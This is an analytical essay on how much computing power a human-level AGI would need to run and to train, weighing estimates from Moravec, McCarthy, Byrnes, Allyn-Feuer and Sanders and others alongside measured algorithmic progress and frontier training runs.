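John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. In 1977, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of the speed Moravec thought was needed to match the brain.

He was equally unimpressed by networks of processors. "Parallelism itself presents no advantages," he wrote, except that many processors are faster than one. He thought parallel machines were awkward to program and worth the trouble only when a task needs extreme speed.

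McCarthy believed that if a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to do what a person does easily, its programmers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. In the board game Go, his example, people divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then consider how the parts affect each other. They do the same in chess, but chess programs treat the position as a whole and compensate with thousands or millions of times as much computation. That method did not work for Go, and in 2007 Go programs were still very bad. McCarthy called this a "scandalous weakness" and predicted that research would sooner or later overcome it.

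Researchers did overcome the difficulty of Go without working out how people divide up a position. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, which took an enormous amount of computation. This counts against McCarthy's view of where progress comes from, but it doesn't refute his claim about hardware, because a program nobody has written might still play Go well on a 1977 computer.

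Chess gives a rough idea of how much computing power better programming can save. According to one comparison, the algorithms of Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, which means the power needed halved roughly every four years. Newer hardware made a far bigger difference, cutting the cost of the winner's computing more than a thousandfold.

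Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has suggested similarly low hardware requirements. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if the most that human programmers could eventually achieve was "AGI on a home computer from 1995". He didn't expect anyone to reach that limit soon, and was unsure whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

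Byrnes looked for a written argument for these figures and found none. A typical home computer of 1995 ran at about 100 MIPS, a tenth of what Moravec thought a single retina required. A machine that only read and wrote text could work without vision, but it would still need memory to store its knowledge. Sixteen megabytes, a generous amount of memory for a home computer at the time, holds the text of about sixteen long novels.

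One defender of low estimates pointed to the demoscene, a hobby in which programmers produce elaborate animations from tiny files. The files can be tiny because short mathematical rules generate the animations, but nobody knows of a short rule that would generate the facts of chemistry or the vocabulary of French.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more careful argument in 2018, starting from the observation that a program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any person. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. He found it conceivable that a machine no cleverer than a crow, but designed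 for science, would do science better than people.

### Copying the algorithm instead of the neurons

Byrnes claims that one RTX 4090 gaming card would probably be enough for a human-level AGI. He started from Carlsmith's synapse-based estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. He preferred the lower figures for the number of synapses and the firing rate, which narrowed the range to 10¹³–10¹⁴ signals a second, and he thought one FLOP per signal was enough.

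He defended the last choice by comparing neurons with transistors. Predicting every measurable detail of a transistor requires a model with dozens of adjustable settings, but an engineer who only wants to know what a chip will calculate can treat each transistor as an on-off switch. Neurons are extremely complicated too, but perhaps most of the detail makes no difference to what they compute.

Byrnes then argued that a program need not imitate neurons. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly, which takes a few ticks of its clock, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, keeping track of thousands of transistors and wires while the simulated chip does the multiplication. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower. Simulating a brain to get intelligence would be similarly wasteful if programmers understood the brain's method and could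 write it directly for a computer chip.

He guessed that this would reduce the work by a factor of about 100, but admitted that he gave no justification for the number. His steps together imply 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. He settled on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound", which is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an RTX 4090. The median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times his upper bound.

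Byrnes's estimate is at or below 10¹⁴ even without the unjustified factor of 100, so that factor matters less than it seems to. His argument depends much more on one FLOP per signal being enough and on somebody discovering the brain's algorithm.

### How much does a brain know?

The card also has to hold the program's knowledge and read it quickly. Moravec allowed 100 terabytes for this, but Byrnes thought an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

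He based this figure on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that it knew about 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary, gossip and science as any person. A person's knowledge of these things would then take up about one gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently memorised 100 bits every second for 25 years would also store about 10 gigabytes.

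An RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes suspected that this was more than necessary, because people don't search their whole memory with every thought. For example, you might not notice that a painting resembles a drawing your friend made in eighth grade until she mentions the drawing.

One commenter objected that Byrnes had confused the amount of information in the brain with the size of an efficient machine for using it. Because the brain's connections are sparse, a graphics card that treated missing connections as zeros and updated everything 100 times a second would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If it handled only the real connections, it would have to fetch about one byte for every operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

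Even 100 cards would hold only 2.4 terabytes. At one byte per synapse, storing the connections would take more than 4,000 cards. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, calculated that 17 H100 data-centre chips could do the brain's arithmetic, but that storing 68 trillion connections would take about 960 of the older A100 chips, costing $24 million for the chips alone.

Byrnes replied that these calculations assume the program needs one simulated connection for every connection in the brain. The brain may use groups of 100 neurons to do something a programmer could write as a single function. It may also represent an idea by a particular pattern of active neurons, where a computer could use a serial number.

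He also doubted that the brain's huge number of synapses saves computation. He estimated that GPT-3 used about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one step of processing and learning, while the tenth of the cortex that he thought did similar work used 3 × 10¹² for a thought lasting a third of a second. The first commenter answered that the two figures were equal within the uncertainty, and that the brain had learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3. The comparison settles little, because neither side could show that GPT-3's step and a human thought accomplish the same amount.

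Another reader found a more basic weakness in the memory estimate. Byrnes had assumed that a 2022 language model already contained all the information needed for human-level language, but the hardest part of his question was how much capacity that ability requires.

In June 2024, Byrnes corrected two mistakes. The first concerned people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Storing that much text would take about 3 gigabytes even with good compression, and possibly much more, so Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100.

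Byrnes had also failed to distinguish knowledge from the capacity to learn. A brain may need to keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas in case one of them later proves right. This could explain why developers get better results by training a large model and compressing it than by training a small one. He thought a running AGI would need that extra capacity less than 1% of the time, and kept his estimate of a 75% chance that a gaming PC would be enough.

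The first correction seems to matter more than Byrnes allowed. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a program with 100 gigabytes of knowledge would not fit. It would fit in the 128 gigabytes of Nvidia's DGX Spark, but that machine could read all 100 gigabytes fewer than three times a second. One affordable computer might still be enough if the program leaves most of its knowledge unused at any moment, as a mixture-of-experts model does.

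### Can engineers match evolution?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a million times Byrnes's upper bound. They started from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and multiplied by about a thousand because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. They then multiplied by another hundred because a neuron constantly computes whether to fire, even when it stays silent.

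They also doubted that early AGIs would be more efficient than the brain. Evolution has had a very long time to improve brains, and engineers still struggle to match muscles, photosynthesis and the membranes that control what enters a cell. They saw no obvious reason why the first designed minds should do better.

But they gave several reasons why machines might need less computation. Computers do arithmetic with thousands of transistors, while people use billions of neurons. An AI working in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell, athletic reflexes or a sex drive. It can also start from words and records, whereas a person has to make sense of raw sights and sounds.

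Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found these considerations so inconclusive that they gave each of ten bands of computing power a 10% probability. The table groups their bands and adds the number of RTX 5070 Ti cards needed at the card's peak 4-bit speed. This is the card in a computer that costs about Moravec's price, adjusted for inflation.

| FLOP/s for one human-level AGI | Compared with their estimate of the brain | Probability | RTX 5070 Ti cards needed |
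|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 1/100,000 or less | 10% | Up to 14 |
| 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 1/10,000 to 1/10 | 30% | 140 to 14,000 |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 1/10 to 10 times | 20% | 140,000 to 1.4 million |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | 10 to 10,000 times | 30% | 14 million to 1.4 billion |
| 10²⁵ or more | 100,000 times or more | 10% | 14 billion or more |

On these figures, the chance that one affordable computer is enough is below 10%, compared with Byrnes's 75%. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Byrnes assumed that programmers had spent about three years improving the first AGI, and was unsure only whether they would have missed some important principle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were partly thinking of early machines, which they thought might be "horribly inefficient".

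They also agreed with Byrnes that cheap AGI would come from programs needing far less computation than the brain. They were more than 99% sure that this would be the reason if, by 2043, machines did human work for what it costs to hire people. They expected chips to improve only ten- to a hundredfold, which was far too little on its own.

### Does hardware or knowledge set the pace?

Even if a small machine is enough to run the right program, researchers may need large machines to find it. Hanson and Moravec argued about this in March 1998. Moravec had claimed that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' computers. Hanson asked whether it would then help to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

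He also questioned Moravec's evidence, which came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought progress in them was limited mainly by computing power. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers might not help much with those.

Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that great computing power was unnecessary. He considered this a "giant mistake" because they had tried to copy only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence is unconscious, and he believed it needed trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson pointed out that by including knowledge, Moravec seemed to concede part of Hanson's objection, because faster chips do not collect knowledge by themselves.

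According to Moravec, AI researchers had lacked computing power mainly because they lacked money. Cheaper parallel machines had not solved the problem. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but communication between them was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. McCarthy's remark about awkward parallel machines was true of this one.

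Moravec then made a simple model of his position. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year when the computers are fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 20 |
| 500 | Doubled | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | A $10 million supercomputer, 100 times | 14 |

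The smaller groups succeed earlier only if they can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec didn't believe ten people could. He compared research to a lottery in which many workers make small contributions and a few get lucky, so success depends on having enough people working on the problem.

In the model, one AI would still cost $10 million a year to run in year 14. Prices would have to halve almost seven more times before it cost the same as an ordinary workstation, which puts the date again at about year 20. Firing researchers therefore produces an expensive AI sooner, but not an affordable one.

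Hanson replied that the model was incomplete unless it included how many experiments were needed and how that number depends on researchers and computers. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. That plan is absurd, which suggests that discoveries take time as well as people and machines. Moravec accepted that other limits would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a hundred trillion operations a second of computing power.

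### A simple method, or a large machine?

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes described a scenario once called "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group discovers a powerful new kind of AI that needs very little hardware. He expects this because he thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. People use the same brain design to farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution did not prepare them for most of these tasks.

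Byrnes thinks language models will never reach full AGI, no matter how large they become. He expects AGI to come from a new method that needs only something like one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. Once that method does anything impressive, he expects that making it superhuman will take 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

His critics answered that almost all recent progress has come from large language models, and that the success of these models is the main reason people expect AGI soon. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding a simple algorithm. One critic added that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, perform about equally well, which suggests that the size of the computation matters more than the design. Another reader replied that all these designs might share the same limitation because they take the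 same general approach.

Byrnes anticipated the question of why nobody had found such a valuable method. He compared the search for one to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs are hard to find but look simple afterwards. The comparison explains how a simple method could go undiscovered for a long time, but it is not evidence that one exists.

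One participant in the discussion estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025. Far more research groups can afford experiments on that scale than could ten years ago, which is a reason to take small experiments seriously even without accepting Byrnes's theory. But the same participant put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress with current methods stalled.

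### What measured software progress can tell us

Researchers have tried to measure how quickly better software reduces the need for hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed for a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collected three estimates that nearly agree:

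- Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months.
- A study of the prices of running models found a threefold improvement a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, a halving every seven and a half months.

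The third estimate, from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), is the most relevant to what a private person could run. They also found that much of the progress on difficult tests required more expensive models. The cost of a fixed ability can fall quickly while the best models keep getting more expensive.

There are good reasons not to assume that the trend of one halving every eight months will hold for the computing needed to run an AGI. If it did hold for ten years, that requirement would fall about 33,000-fold. Five RTX 5070 Ti cards would then be enough even if the starting requirement were 10²⁰ FLOP/s, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure for the brain.

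Small computers seem to have gained much less from better software than large ones. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important inventions from that period by removing them from small models and measuring the difference. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

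*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own research, explains that most of the 22,000-fold gain came from inventions whose advantage grows with the amount of training computation. What looks like a series of clever discoveries may therefore be largely the effect of bigger computers. This weakens the gain as evidence that software can replace hardware, because someone training a model on a small machine would have received only a small part of it.

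Estimates for recent years vary more widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the computation needed to train a model to match an existing one fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These figures include improvements in the later stages of training, which the older studies mostly left out.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily match such models with less computation. The commenter expected that excluding those two would give a rate similar to the older estimates. Developers may also have tuned later models for the tests, and reasoning models save training computation partly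 by using more computation each time they run.

Researchers disagree about which improvements to count. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes treats some newer training methods as new abilities that cannot be expressed as gains in efficiency. One such method rewards a model for answers that a computer can check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. A reader disagreed with Byrnes, because a small model trained with these methods can match a much larger one trained without them. Counting the methods as efficiency gains raises estimates of software progress but does not change what any machine can do.

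All these measurements compare ways of reaching an ability that some model already has. They can't show how much computation it will take to reach an ability no model has, or how close programs are to the minimum possible. They are also of little use for judging Byrnes's prediction, because they track improvements to language models and he expects a different method.

Not every improvement will reach the owner of a small computer. Anthropic said that its "compute multipliers", improvements that let it get more from the same hardware, build on one another and are hard for competitors to copy (quoted in Willison, 2026).

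### Forecasts and limits on hardware

If a small machine is enough, we can't use the price of computing to predict when AGI will arrive. Moravec could estimate a date because he assumed that suitable programs would appear soon after suitable hardware. McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict the date because it depended on ideas that were still undiscovered. AGI could also arrive suddenly, because the first people to find the right program would already have the computers to run it.

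Some people want AGI to arrive early so that fewer powerful chips will exist when it does. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that. By January 2023, Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to people with gaming PCs. If each card could run a human-level AGI, there were already enough of them to change the world.

Limits on large data centres would also do less good. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could use the method once it was known. Even if training still needed a data centre, somebody would eventually leak the finished model, and private owners could then run it. Yudkowsky similarly told the journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that no reasonable law could delay AI for very long when computers were everywhere.

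Byrnes thinks that large companies would offer little protection from hobbyists' AIs just by having more powerful ones. Companies might keep that lead, because a method that works on one card should work better on a hundred thousand. But whether an AI can design a dangerous virus depends on its own ability, and a more powerful AI elsewhere helps only if its owners use it to prevent the attack.

The evidence that large machines benefit most from new algorithms makes hardware limits look more useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as moderate evidence that restrictions on algorithms would fail unless governments also restricted computing power. Limits on computing power might also slow software progress, although they would give developers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less of it.

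Whether such limits could be enforced would depend on how much hardware the program needs. A machine with 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take more than 140,000 RTX 5070 Ti cards and a power supply of tens of megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Nobody could detect a single card from its electricity use, because it draws about as much power as a gaming PC.

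## Why training takes far more hardware than running

A program that runs on a gaming PC need not have been developed on one. Moravec never expected the cheap machine to do all its own learning. Early robot programs took up only a few hundred thousand bytes, and programmers wrote them by hand. By 1998 the programs had grown to tens of millions of bytes and learned most of their content from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

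Training a program like this took months or years, but every customer's copy came already trained. Animals can't copy their learning in this way. Moravec therefore wanted factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and turn it into efficient programs for the robots.

AI companies now work in much the same way. They train a model in a data centre, then copy its parameters to thousands of servers or publish them for anyone to download. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, is close to what Moravec meant by efficient programs. But most people use the largest models over the internet, so in his terms those models never leave the factory. He greatly underestimated how much more powerful the factory's computers would have to be.

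### What a training run does

In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model reads text and guesses each token before seeing it. For one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each parameter would have improved the guess. This takes about four more operations per parameter. The totals are therefore:

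training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens read

running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the first formula plus a term for comparing tokens with each other. This extra term matters mainly for very long texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters that are active for each token.

Training on a token takes only three times as much computation as running the model on it, so the large difference comes from the number of tokens. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for the finished model to write 60 trillion tokens. A computer writing 100 tokens a second, day and night, would need 19,000 years to write that many.

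Running a model takes little computing power for one person but a lot for a company with millions of customers, which can process trillions of tokens quickly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to run models for users.

Training and running also have different bottlenecks. When a model generates text for one person, memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. In pretraining, though, the text already exists, so the processor can use each parameter on thousands of tokens before fetching the next. Arithmetic speed then becomes the main limit.

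Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest assistant. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning can get very little information from a lot of computation. Pretraining compares the model's prediction with the real text at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may generate 20,000 tokens and receive a single score. At that length, 64 attempts at each of a million problems would produce about 1.3 trillion tokens, which would take about 400 years at 100 tokens a second. One machine could shorten this by running many attempts at once, but it would need memory for all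 of them.

### A frontier training run on one machine

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Most of the largest known models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a few had probably passed 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 4 had taken the most, about 5 × 10²⁶.

A computer at Moravec's price could realistically do 10¹⁴ operations a second. An RTX 5070 Ti reaches at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and real training runs fall well short of a chip's peak. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, one machine would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4 would take it 160,000 years.

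The table compares this machine with larger ones. It assumes that an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, sustains 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that adding chips causes no delays.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One affordable machine | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 years |
| Moravec's factory computer, 1,000 times as powerful | 10¹⁷ | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 9.5 months |
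| 100,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |

To finish in three months, the factory would need about 130,000 times the computing power of the affordable machine, or 32,000 H100s. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, the chips alone would cost more than $800 million.

Machines of this size are no longer unusual. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had been doubling every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. That rate gives a sixteenfold increase by December 2026. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, about 600 times the number needed for a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

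Even with falling prices, one cheap computer won't be able to handle such a run soon. To complete it in a year, the computer would have to be 32,000 times as fast, which is 15 doublings. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, that will take 25 to 37 years. Better algorithms could shorten the wait, although small machines seem to have gained less from them than large ones.

Copying a trained model makes the expense of training it much easier to justify. If 100 million people each used a copy, each person's share of the training would be 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the affordable machine could do in under three hours. But a hundred-millionth of the training doesn't produce a usable model, so somebody has to pay for the entire run first.

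### Could one machine learn as a child does?

A child learns to talk, reason and eventually do science with one brain that runs on about 20 watts, so perhaps one machine could learn to do the same without a data centre.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The machine in the table would need about 300 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred such machines could do it in three if they lost no time communicating.

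These times depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, one machine could do 30 years of a brain's work in 30 years. With 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range from synapse counts, the same work would take 30,000 years, almost as long as the frontier training run would take.

One objection to counting only a lifetime's computation is that it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's structure, its drives and the ways it learns. Simulating evolution with just 10,000 people over 10,000 generations, at 10²⁴ FLOP per life, would take 10³² FLOP. The affordable machine would need more than twice the age of the universe to do this.

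But evolution can't have put much detailed knowledge into the brain. Moravec pointed out that the human genome has only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons. By his estimate of one byte per synapse, an adult brain stores about 100,000 times as much as the genome. He compared the brain's regions to blocks of marble that learning carves into shape. So evolution probably supplied a general plan and some learning rules, which engineers would have to discover only once. The enormous amount of computation evolution needed is therefore part of discovering how to build a mind, and each training run doesn't have to repeat it. Engineers may well find a faster way than random mutation.

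Children also need far less text than language models. Someone who hears or reads 15,000 words a day takes in about 160 million by the age of 30. With 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. But the brain would have about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP available for each word, roughly 2,000 times what the model uses per token. The brain uses much of this for seeing, moving and other work, but some of it may help people learn more from each sentence.

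Children also get a great deal of other data. If each of the million fibres in one optic nerve carries ten signals a second, as in Moravec's calculation, an eye sends the brain about 6 × 10¹⁵ signals during 30 years of waking life. That is nearly 200 times the number of tokens in the example. But vision is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because people who are blind from birth learn language well. Children can also ask questions and try things out, while a model in pretraining can't influence what text it gets.

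The child's efficiency helps the single-machine argument only if programmers can reproduce it, and nobody knows how the brain learns so efficiently. Language models learn by sending information about their errors backwards through the network, and neuroscientists haven't established whether the brain does something similar. Carlsmith assumed that learning requires at most about as much computation as the rest of the brain's signalling. If the real process takes much more computation to imitate, the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP will be too low.

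Training the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took as much computation as a human brain does in three lifetimes. Models of that size can write software, but Ellis, who used them in his business, would not let them work unsupervised. So a lifetime's worth of FLOP does not produce a human-like mind with present methods. Byrnes's prediction that a new method will train an AGI on something like one gaming card could still be right, but it depends on someone discovering that method rather than on the FLOP count.

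Finding the method on one machine would also be slow. Testing each learning rule to the equivalent of age 30 would take decades, even on a computer as fast as the brain. Small experiments and early signs of success would save time if they predicted later results. More computers would let a researcher test several rules at once.

### Do developers still need giant machines?

In May 2026, Lockwood argued that AI no longer needs giant supercomputers, even for training. He had worked on Microsoft's largest training systems and now works for VAST, which sells data infrastructure for AI. He therefore has a commercial interest in what customers build, although it isn't obvious which side of the argument that interest favours.

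His main evidence is OpenAI's expensive "magic" model, which the company withdrew after five months. The graphics processors used to train it were among the first produced, and much of the other equipment was also new, so engineers kept finding faults nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch the system around the clock. A training run could also seem normal for weeks and then fail, leaving the developers with a useless model.

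OpenAI's first reasoning model was much better received, and Lockwood thinks it was trained on a smaller, older supercomputer. Lockwood infers this because the two models came out close together, Microsoft had not mentioned a second giant machine, and OpenAI never released a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train, as it had for the other model. None of these facts shows how much computation the reasoning model used.

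Lockwood also looked at a couple of dozen recent production training runs. Most developers seemed to be training moderately sized models for hours or days. A large cluster is still useful for these jobs because it can train many copies of a model on different parts of the data and combine what they learn after every step. A job that takes a month on 10,000 processors could take three days on 100,000, at about the same cost, and the developers would find out much sooner if something had gone wrong.

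Even Lockwood's smaller example is far from an affordable machine. Ten thousand H100s running for a month would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chips would cost $260 million at 2025 prices. Lockwood argues against building ever larger clusters, but his argument gives little support to the idea of training a leading model on one computer.

A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 supports him. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many had taken far less, and some of the models under that threshold had advanced the frontier. More than a year after Grok 4 was released, Anthropic was therefore making some of the best available models with less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training computation.

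backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another reader thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably passed 10²⁶. backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

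Meanwhile, companies have kept building. Lockwood attributes this mostly to "sunk cost", meaning they had already committed the money. His best example is Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputer in Wisconsin, designed to join hundreds of thousands of processors into one machine. Developers bought the site in mid-2023, just after GPT-4 gave companies a strong reason to build bigger models, and construction was due to finish in 2026.

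Sunk cost can explain why Microsoft finished Fairwater, but it doesn't explain new orders well. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also still pursuing large training runs in July 2026, when, according to FutureSearch, it said that pretraining for Gemini 4 was under way and called it the "most ambitious" it had attempted.

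The Next Web reported a different explanation from Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind. He called the spending a bet on AI that improves itself, and admitted that current revenue could not justify the spending. Such a bet could fail, but people who make it are doing more than finishing old projects.

Google DeepMind also attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and more investment in the organisation, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company was not crediting AI systems that do research, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as a main finding that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. This is good evidence that computing power still helps, but it doesn't show that one giant training run was responsible for the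 high score.

Companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments. OpenAI needed its processors for customers and research, so it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of them for three months on a single much larger run, You told Transformer. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.

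Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

In this model, giving the same researchers ten times as much computing power makes progress 2.8 times as fast. The organisation METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once you count the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought to test its researchers' additional ideas. The model's exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on this equation.

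Lockwood could therefore be right that individual runs no longer need the biggest possible machine, even though companies still have good reasons to buy more chips. A laboratory that trains a successful model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used much more computation on the experiments that showed it how to do so. A competitor who copied the method could skip those experiments, but would still need thousands of chips for the final run.

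### Training a large model on one graphics processor

Training also needs much more memory than running. In the usual method, each parameter takes up at least 12 bytes. Two hold the parameter and two hold the gradient, the direction in which to change it. The other eight hold running averages of past gradients, which keep the changes steady. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs at least 840 gigabytes for training, compared with 35 gigabytes for running at 4 bits per parameter. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of its calculations.

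Yuan and colleagues' MegaTrain system keeps nearly all of this in the computer's ordinary memory, which costs less than a graphics processor's own memory. A language model consists of layers that process the text in turn. The graphics processor receives one layer's parameters, uses them on a large batch of text, and discards them before moving to the next layer. After the last layer, it goes through the layers in reverse order to calculate the gradients, which it sends to ordinary memory. The computer's main processor then updates the parameters.

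This could leave the graphics processor waiting for data most of the time. MegaTrain avoids much of the delay by loading the next layer while the processor works on the current one. When the researchers switched this off in one test, the speed fell by 31%. A large batch also helps, because the processor does more work per transfer. To save memory, MegaTrain discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when needed.

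MegaTrain trained models with up to 120 billion parameters using one H200, a data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory, and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. In tests with smaller models, it was as accurate as standard methods. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 38% of mathematics problems correctly before training and about 92% after training with either MegaTrain or an older system.

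All these models had already been pretrained elsewhere, and the researchers were fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Their mathematics data had about 276,500 examples, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Work at this scale suits the people Yuan and colleagues wanted to help. The researchers cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two had, on average, more than one H100 per student.

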